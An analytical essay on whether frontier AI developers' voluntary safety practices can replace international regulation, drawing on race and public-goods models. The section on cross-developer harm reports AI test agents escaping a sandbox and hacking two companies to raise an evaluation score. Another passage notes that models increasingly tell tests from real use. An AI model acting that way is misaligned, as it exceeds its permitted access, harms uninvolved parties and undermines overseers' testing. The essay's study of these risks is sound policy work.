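# Whether AI developers' own safety practices can substitute for international regulation

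## The two approaches and what it would mean for one to replace the other

A small number of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and decide for themselves most of what they do to keep those systems safe. Some governments have begun to require some of these safety measures by law, mostly within their own borders, and researchers have drafted treaties that would go further. One view is that nobody can enforce an AI rule in every country, so careful engineering and company safeguards matter more than global rules. The opposing view is that a careful company cannot rely on its rivals to be careful too, so only binding rules that apply to all of them would be enough.

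A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Because that level keeps rising, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group of experts, defines the frontier by what models can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

### What developers do by choice

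Developer-level safety practice is anything a developer voluntarily does to make its systems safer. It starts in training, where a model first learns from a large body of data and the developer then trains it further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and keep to its task. Technical alignment is the research and engineering behind this, and it aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend.

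Developers also run safety evaluations, which measure what a model can do and where it fails, and have people deliberately attack it (red teaming). The results sometimes change a release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, and closing abusers' accounts. Bengio and colleagues also warn that testing has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

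These measures protect the public only while the developer controls the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters and train the refusals away, so developers spend money on securing the weights. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, so their developers cannot be sure that users will keep a safeguard added later.

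A frontier safety policy is a company's published account of which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025.

A developer can also pace its work, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on its guardrails. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build successors, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

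Amodei had himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Reuters attributed the difference to investors and the race with other laboratories. The alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. A developer can promise to bear it through a unilateral commitment, which holds whatever rivals do, or a competitor-contingent commitment, which applies only if rivals behave in a stated way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a unilateral commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. That access helps with verification, the means by which one party can check that another keeps its promises.

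### What international regulation would consist of

International regulation means binding rules on AI development that several states adopt together, by treaty or by harmonised national laws. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most start from the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Computation is a rough guide to danger because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. It is also a practical guide because chips are physical objects that officials can find and count.

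Developers would have to meet conditions above a threshold, but proposals disagree by a factor of ten thousand on where to set it, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some drafts add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may build models, and a few add another above which nobody may. Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty would require audits of models, information security and company governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

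States could pursue the same end through harmonised laws, with each state passing and enforcing matching requirements at home. An agency could serve either arrangement, and its advocates differ over how strong it should be. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want an international AI agency that would keep a common evidence base, support shared standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build the capacity to regulate. It would not license every model, and it would have much less power than the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material.

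Much of this would be familiar to a careful developer. Auditors under a treaty would run the same kinds of evaluation that companies run now. As Scholefield and colleagues point out, evaluators cannot yet certify that a system is safe, and this limit would apply to treaty auditors too. The two approaches differ mainly in who decides, who checks, and what happens to a developer that refuses to comply.

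Domestic law lies between developers' own safety practices and international regulation. It binds developers, but only as far as one jurisdiction's authority reaches, and a later government can undo it. President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 President Trump told officials to terminate Biden's measures on advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The European Union's AI Act, which singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, is closer to international regulation because it covers all the member states. Export controls work differently, by letting one state restrict what buyers in another can obtain, such as advanced chips. They may slow a foreign rival without its consent, but they impose no duty of care on the rival. Any restriction with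 borders also risks leakage, in which the restricted activity moves to places or actors that the restriction does not reach.

Most governance of the most capable systems is currently at the voluntary end of this range. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and included the laboratories' own commitments because they are the mechanism actually governing those systems, but considered them the weakest institutional design of the six.

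### Four claims inside the word "substitute"

A practice substitutes for a rule if it achieves the rule's purpose without the rule, and complements the rule if each works better with the other. The claim that company practices can substitute for international regulation can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The strongest claim is that developers' own safety practices make international regulation unnecessary. If every developer already behaved as a good treaty would require, the treaty would add nothing. A single capable developer could refute this claim by skipping those practices, if it could do harm that other developers' precautions would not contain. A record of companies dropping costly safeguards whenever rivals gained on them could also refute it.

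A more modest claim is that developers' own safety practices are second best, the most anyone can get while international rules are missing. Someone who believes this may still badly want a treaty. Refuting the claim would require showing that states could soon agree on adequate rules and enforce them, or that the practices themselves do harm, perhaps by making a dangerous race look responsible. Proof that global rules are infeasible would support the second-best claim but not the claim that rules are unnecessary, since rules could be both necessary and infeasible.

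Others mean that companies' practices help legislators write rules later. Companies find out by trial which tests, reports and audits are workable, and legislators then write those into law. This view would be false if legislators did not use what companies had learned, or if voluntary schemes regularly served as a reason to delay legislation.

The last claim is that an additional researcher, or an additional million dollars, would do more good in a laboratory than in a negotiation. Someone who thinks rules are essential may still believe this, and no general argument about which approach matters more can settle it. The claim fails if the neglected opportunities are in regulation, for example if a modest sum spent on verification methods would make an agreement possible. It is also irrelevant wherever the two kinds of work draw on different people and money, since nobody then has to choose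 between them.

Chesterman and Hall write that voluntary commitments "have a role" but "cannot substitute for public authority". They reject the boldest claim and leave the other three open.

### The case for developer practices

The argument that company safeguards and progress in alignment do more than global rules can be put in four premises.

1. Nobody can enforce rules on AI development everywhere.
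2. A rule with gaps binds only those who comply.
3. The safety of an AI system depends on how its developer builds it.
4. Good methods can spread from one developer to another without compulsion.

Conclusion: work on developers' practices and on alignment does more for safety than work on global rules.

The state of national institutions gives some support to the premise about enforcement. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in verification and compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. These findings describe what states can do now and are a poor guide to what they could do if they tried. However, the group left out military systems, where states would presumably resist inspection most.

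The fullest recent statement of the premise about how developers build is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei argues that AI does not carry a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether criminals can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is "willing (or required)" to hold it back. As "or required" implies, a law can also change how a company builds, so the premise is as useful to an advocate of regulation as to an opponent.

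The argument therefore depends mainly on the idea that good methods spread. A race to the top is competition that raises safety standards rather than weakening them. Amodei describes two ways this happens. Rivals can adopt a safety technique once someone has published it. Companies also take more interest in a responsible practice when recruits, at his request, tell them it was why they chose Anthropic instead. Amodei has a stake in this argument, though his account is specific. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think will get them the job. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to race for capability to lead on safety, which draws others into both races, and that even Anthropic's safety standard is still far too low.

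Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A rule that leaves out many countries may still cover every developer able to build a frontier model. Good practice has to reach the developers that a rule would miss, so a laboratory that would evade a treaty would have to copy a rival's safety methods voluntarily. That is easy to believe of methods that take little time or money or that improve the product, but much harder to believe of a six-week delay.

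### The case for common rules

The opposing argument also has four premises.

1. One developer's failure can harm everyone, including people who never dealt with it.
2. Safety costs a developer speed or money.
3. Competition punishes a developer that bears this cost alone.
4. No developer can count on its rivals' restraint.

Conclusion: careful development will last only if binding rules hold all developers to it together.

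The argument so far supports binding rules, whether national or international. Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why many researchers think national rules are not enough. AI-related harms cross borders. Checking compliance probably requires cooperation between states, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. And states compete as companies do, so a country that regulates alone may fear falling behind. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta opposes government review before release for this reason, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. An advocate of common rules would accept the worry about unequal delay but conclude that the same delay should apply to developers in every country.

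The argument is weakest when it moves from the need for common rules to proposing them as the remedy, because such rules may be both necessary and unattainable. The premise about cost also needs qualifying. Some safety work pays for itself by making a product more reliable, so competition gives developers no reason to skip it. The argument applies fully only to practices that leave a developer slower or poorer than a rival that doesn't adopt them.

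### Shared distrust and present positions

Both arguments start from doubt that others will restrain themselves. Advocates of developer practices expect some states and laboratories to evade any rule, so they favor work that needs nobody else's consent. Advocates of common rules expect rivals to cut corners unless something stops them. Yet the first group trusts competitors to copy good methods, and the second trusts governments, which also compete with one another, to accept limits and admit inspectors. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much safety costs and how well compliance can be verified. If safety were nearly free, rivals would adopt it without a treaty, and if checking were easy, states could sign a treaty without having to take one another's word.

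Few people now hold either argument in its pure form. The US administration has come near the first. President Trump said that AI companies "have to self-police" when he signed a voluntary accord with their leaders (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). His reasons have had more to do with national advantage than with the merits of company safeguards. In May 2026 he put off signing an order on AI, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). Supporters of common rules include Chesterman and Hall, Scholefield and colleagues, and Team Human's online creators, whose *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". AI company employees also asked for an international effort in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*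 (2026), signed by trade unions, religious groups and campaigners, calls for independent oversight in place of industry self-regulation, though it seeks public authority in general more than a treaty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, likewise doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei proposed to slow a race his own company was winning.

Amodei supports both approaches. He relies on the race to the top and calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also wants legislation that would bind every American frontier developer, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Pielemeier and colleagues list among Anthropic's ideas a treaty to slow AI self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War agreements that limited strategic arms. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the law he proposes,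 so in his view they prepare the way for regulation but don't replace it.

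## Why one developer's safety depends on what the others do

The case for common rules starts with the claim that one developer's failure can harm people who never dealt with it. This happened on a small scale in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a locked environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Neither company had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training.

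Advocates of common rules worry about a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including the careful developers. How much one developer's care lowers the chance of such a catastrophe depends on how the risks from all developers combine, and on whether rivals respond by becoming more careful or less.

### How the risks combine

If developers' failures are independent of one another, the chance of a year without catastrophe is the product of each developer's chance of not causing one. Suppose, for illustration, that four careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a fifth, careless developer has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of a year without catastrophe is then 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 0.77, which leaves a 23 per cent chance of at least one.

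If the four careful developers became ten times safer, at 0.1 per cent each, the overall risk would fall only to 20 per cent. If they stayed at 1 per cent and the fifth developer matched them, it would fall to 5 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption, since developers use similar methods and may overlook the same problems. But even without it, the overall risk cannot be lower than that of the riskiest developer. The overall risk would be 20 per cent if the careful developers failed only in years when the careless one also failed, and 24 per cent if no two developers ever failed in the same year.

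The sum also treats each developer's risk as fixed, but one developer's conduct may change another's. Suppose the four careful developers publish their safety methods and the fifth adopts enough of them to cut its risk from 20 to 15 per cent. The overall risk then falls to 18 per cent, a bigger improvement than the four could achieve by making their own systems perfectly safe. In this example, a careful developer reduces risk mainly through its effect on others. It could also increase risk that way, if its products pushed the fifth developer to hurry.

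### Weakest links and best shots

Safety from catastrophe is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone contributes. If each landowner on a coast builds one stretch of a sea wall, the wall keeps out the sea only up to the height of its lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone contributes.

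The economist Scott Barrett later applied this way of thinking to problems between states. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot problem, because one capable country would be enough.

Several AI hazards come close to the weakest-link case. A single developer could build a system that escapes control. A thief needs only one copy of a dangerous model's weights and will target the company that guards them least well. Criminals who can choose between models will use the least protected one that is good enough for their purpose, and a single open-weight release may serve all of them. The match is not exact, because careful developers still add a small amount of risk. Economists use the term "weaker-link goods" for cases where the smallest contribution matters most but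 the others also matter.

Discovering an alignment method, like finding and repairing a flaw in widely used software, is closer to a best-shot good, because one laboratory can do the work and publish the result for every other laboratory to use. But an alignment method makes a system safer only if the system's developer applies it, so applying it is a weakest-link problem. This explains some of the disagreement between people who stress alignment research, who are usually thinking of the discovery, and people who stress common rules, who are thinking of the developer that ignores it.

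The distinction also affects who contributes. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to leave the work to others most often with best-shot goods and least often with weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A smaller effort adds nothing to a best-shot good if someone else has already made a bigger one, whereas anyone who shirks on a weakest-link good reduces the amount they receive themselves.

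That sounds encouraging for AI safety, and some theory supports it. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can devise self-enforcing arrangements for weaker-link goods that leave some countries better off and none worse off. In these settings, however, a country that shirks saves only what it would have contributed, while a developer that skimps on safety may also win a market or a lead over a rival country.

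### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the competition for that prize in *Racing to the Precipice*, which later work on AI races still cites. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

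A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the spread of ability, μ, is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams' choices are in equilibrium when no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs, and finding that level takes only a few steps.

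1. Let every team choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n.
2. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
3. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. The winning system is safe with probability s in either case, and the team values its own safe success more than a rival's by e. The gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ.
4. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its system is now more dangerous by ε. The cost of the cut is therefore ε/n.
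5. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams choose complete safety whenever the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues use the same formula and cap, and set the chance of disaster at 1 − s.

More teams make the race more dangerous, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting its precautions. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Less enmity makes the race safer. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams would both choose complete safety without any rule. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, so binding rules are not the only remedy in their model.

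The case of two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 shows what one team can achieve alone. The results in the table are calculated from the model's assumptions and were not published by Armstrong and colleagues.

| Situation | Safety levels | First team's chance of winning | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams race | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| A common rule requires complete safety | 1 and 1 | 50% | 100% |
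| First team commits to complete safety, rival responds | 1 and 0.82 | 33% | 88% |
| First team commits to complete safety, rival takes no precautions | 1 and 0 | 0% | 0% |

The common rule makes the outcome safe and leaves each team's chance of winning unchanged, because both slow down equally. When only the first team commits, a rival that chooses safety level s wins with probability 1 − s²/2. With e = 1 the rival cares only about winning safely, so it chooses the s that maximises s(1 − s²/2), which is √(2/3), or about 0.82. The rival then wins two times in three, and the overall chance of a safe outcome is (2/3 × 0.82) + (1/3 × 1), or about 88 per cent.

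A lone commitment therefore achieves about three quarters of what the rule does, which gives some support to advocates of developer practices. The rival becomes more careful because it no longer needs to cut so many corners to win. The careful team wins less often than in the race, but it is no worse off, because its chance of winning safely rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

However, the commitment has to bind the team that makes it. Once its rival has settled at 0.82, the first team would do best to cut its own safety to about 0.70. The rival would then have reason to cut its own safety further, and both would gradually return towards 0.5. Each team would also prefer the other to commit, since the uncommitted team wins safely 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the common rule.

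The commitment achieves nothing against a rival that never takes precautions. The rival's score is never below zero and the careful team's is never above it, so the careful team always loses and never builds its safe system. Even its best reply, cutting its safety to one third, would raise the chance of a safe outcome to only about 7 per cent. The value of one team's caution therefore depends almost entirely on what kind of rival it has.

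*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states behave like the reckless rival. In the model, a state that is behind usually leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. A capable state facing a bitter enemy may gamble on the technology while still behind.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

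Axios described the laboratories' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", which is the usual description. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by being careless whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual care to mutual carelessness. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be, and turns careless only because it fears being the only careful one.

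*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general condition for when a company will cooperate, meaning that it maintains an acceptable investment in responsible development. Let *p* be the probability that the company's rival cooperates, and let the company's payoff be *a* when both cooperate, *b* when only the company does, *c* when only its rival does, and *d* when neither does. The company should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

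An example with invented numbers shows how the games differ. Let a = 3, b = 0 and d = 1. If exploiting a careful rival is worth c = 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The condition becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which is never true, so the company should not cooperate however much it trusts its rival. Lowering c to 2 and leaving the other payoffs unchanged gives the assurance game. The condition becomes 3p > p + 1, so the company should cooperate whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

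Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for example through fines or liability. In an assurance game, good information about what rivals are doing may be enough, and a commitment conditional on competitors' behavior can work because each side wants to keep its promise as long as the other does. Askell and colleagues point out that the assurance game is easier to solve, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, though the reverse isn't true. They add that companies deal with each other repeatedly, so the prospect of retaliation makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single round.

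AI developers' incentives to race depend partly on how dangerous they think the technology is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers two sides that can each build superintelligence or hold back. If one side holds back, the other gets 0 by holding back too. If it builds instead, it gains W if the system is aligned and loses D if the system causes a catastrophe. Building alone is therefore worse than holding back if the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

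Above the threshold the race is an assurance game, and the post concludes that an agreement would not strictly need enforcement, only verification that both sides were complying. The algebra is right, but each side uses its own estimates. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent may still be in a prisoner's dilemma while a more worried rival is in an assurance game, and the rival then cannot safely hold back. One commenter pointed out that leaders who expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

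*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Standard investment theory predicts that a firm facing a large possible loss will wait. In this paper's model, the possible loss falls on everyone, so it doesn't affect any competitor's choice between acting and waiting, and they race however large the catastrophe would be. In the LessWrong post, too, a side that expects its rival to build gains no safety by holding back, but the danger does matter when the rival is also prepared to stop. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether mutual restraint is a real possibility.

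*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady speed g, more slowly than a firm advancing at full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

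The result depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger in a single number, the effective hazard.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With the illustrative values α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down itself. In one example, the leading firm can either race at once or wait at the safety threshold until a rival that always races has caught up. Waiting gives it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing. The firm that slows down alone therefore does lose profit, as the case for common rules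 requires, but in this example it loses only about 1.5 per cent. A company that cared only about profit would not accept that loss, but one that cared even slightly about the public might.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, which supports those who are counting on alignment research. But when risk grows in proportion to the firms' lead over the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

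### How much being first is worth

All these results assume that arriving first brings a substantial advantage. Askell and colleagues say that this assumption may be wrong. A company that arrives later can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation, and some research on other markets finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They also explain that drug companies, which compete to reach the market early too, have not abandoned safety because regulation, liability and customers' demands make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. AI companies face weaker versions of these pressures, partly because customers find it hard to judge how safe a model is.

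Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much the prize matters. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the period in which AI progresses from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gains from finishing early, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Gan takes the main figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

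If the laboratories chose one speed together, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it brings 33 times as much safety as the laboratories would require if they decided together. Most of this difference comes from competition for the commercial prize. If a head start counted for half as much in winning the prize, the racing laboratories would put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 per cent, and the risk would be 49 per cent.

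Gan also calculates what one laboratory can do alone. If it adopts the speed the three would have chosen jointly, its two rivals slow down only part of the way, cutting the share of their computing power spent on research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Milder restraint by one laboratory achieves a similar proportion of the reduction. When one laboratory cuts its research share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three had to do the same.

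This is much worse than the three quarters in the two-team race because the two models differ in which systems can cause a disaster and in the number of rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a careful team that wins removes the danger from its rival. In Gan's model, every laboratory adds to the danger for as long as it keeps developing, and there are two rivals instead of one. Gan's model is closer to the present industry, where several companies run powerful systems at the same time.

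Gan's figures for the common rule should also be read with some caution. The 6 per cent risk assumes the speed that the three laboratories would choose jointly, which is close to a halt because it leaves only 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 per cent. If all three laboratories kept racing but raised their safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, the risk would fall to 54 per cent, even though they would use some of the extra safety to go faster. A modest rule on speed and a large voluntary effort on safety would therefore leave similar levels of risk.

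Gan applies the model to the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 and predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own speed.

In most of the models, more competitors mean more danger. In Gan's model, two racing laboratories produce a 53 per cent risk and four produce 81 per cent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms in its model race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less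 likely to win against many others.

### Voluntary commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an option between a lone developer's promise and a rule for everyone. In the model, developers choose whether to promise to work safely, and those who break the promise face a penalty.

In the model, pairs of developers race for a prize. Unsafe development costs less than safe development and is faster by a factor of s (in the earlier model, s was a safety level). An unsafe developer that wins has a probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful. The model produces three zones.

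- If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers choose safety by themselves, and it is also best for them as a group.
- If r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), safety would be best for the group, but developers drift into unsafe work.
- If r is below 1 − 1/s, taking risks is best for the group as well, and punishing it wastes useful innovation.

In most of Han and colleagues' examples, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. At that speed, the middle zone covers risks of about 33 to 78 per cent. Intervention is needed only in this zone, and regulators may not know whether they are in it until the technology is already in use.

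In a model by Han and colleagues, two developers can agree before each race to work safely. If both agree and one then cheats, the other developer or an outside institution punishes the cheater by slowing it down. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refuses to promise. The most successful strategy in much of the middle zone is a strict version of a competitor-contingent commitment. A developer using it works safely if the other has promised to, punishes the other for cheating, and takes risks if the other refuses to promise. When penalties are not very efficient, punishing only broken agreements produces more safety in the middle zone than punishing all unsafe work. It also leaves developers free to take risks in the low-risk zone.

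This argument supports voluntary schemes, but less than the paper's title suggests. Developers choose whether to join, but after that the commitments need an effective penalty. When punishment takes a lot of resources relative to the damage it does to the cheater, developers that promise and then cheat begin to survive. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing commitments through contracts, loss of reputation, or a body such as the European Union or the United Nations.

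A deeper problem with using the model for catastrophic risks is that a developer that causes a disaster loses its own winnings but harms nobody else, so "best for the group" means best for the developers. If a disaster also harmed the public, risk-taking would be desirable under fewer conditions. A developer that declined to promise could still endanger everyone, and the scheme could not stop it.

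### What rivals know about each other

A common rule or a conditional promise requires developers to have some way to see what others are doing. Yet Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model of a race, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. With two teams, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability. The chance is 67 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and the same when each knows both teams' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind.

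Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they discover that they are far apart and harder if they discover that they are nearly level. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

Fudenberg and Koh favour openness. In one version of their model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its new system. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can use the delay to build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is neither very low nor very high, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay. Amodei's promise to give evaluators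 the same access as an employee would also shorten it if rivals could learn what the evaluators found.

These findings are compatible. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how close the competition is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond to a breach by racing. That threat deters a breach only if the firms would notice it. Since real developers also react to one another over months and years, transparency is more likely to help than to harm, at least where companies or states have some agreement to check.

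### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that safer systems are slower or more expensive, so their results don't apply to safety work that costs little or improves the product. They also leave out how safety methods spread. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot learn safety techniques from each other, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. The models therefore cannot be used to test the hope that rivals will copy a careful developer, which is the most important part of the case for developer practices.

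The models also simplify the people in charge. Askell and colleagues assume that companies want only profit, though they say they do not believe this. Employees and executives often care about what their products do to other people, which makes cooperation easier than the models predict. Companies can also be careless unintentionally, by failing to foresee a problem, and no change in incentives would fully prevent that. Even in simple race games, people do not all play alike. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing such a game used more extreme strategies than human players did.

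The exact numbers are not very reliable, because nobody has measured enmity between AI companies and the 75 per cent in Gan's model comes from a scenario. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, racing is still much more dangerous than a common rule, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

The models also tend to overstate the benefits of common rules, because they usually assume that every developer obeys them. Gan notes that a laboratory that secretly broke such a rule would still improve its chance of winning. In the two-team race, if one team obeys a rule and the other secretly breaks it, the result is the same as if only one team had made a promise. The chance of a safe outcome is 88 per cent if the cheating team chooses its safety level with some care, and zero if it takes no precautions.

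## Whether technical progress can make safety cheap enough to spread without rules

Most of the race models assume that a safer system takes longer to build or costs more to run. If researchers could make safer systems as quick to build and as cheap to run as less safe ones, developers would gain nothing by skipping safety, and much of the case for common rules would no longer apply.

### How safety could spread unasked

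Companies adopt some safety methods because the methods improve the product. A raw language model, which has only learned to continue text, is hard to direct. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early model trained on people's ratings to follow instructions, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to raw models of similar size. In one comparison, people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, reports these results in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. DeepMind and Anthropic trained their own assistants in much the same way, although no law required it.

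A safety method that attracts no customers may still spread if it is cheap to adopt. Only one laboratory needs to discover it, because the others can use the published result. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. If that is right, a careful laboratory could protect the public even from a developer that copied none of its methods.

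### What the cost of safety consists of

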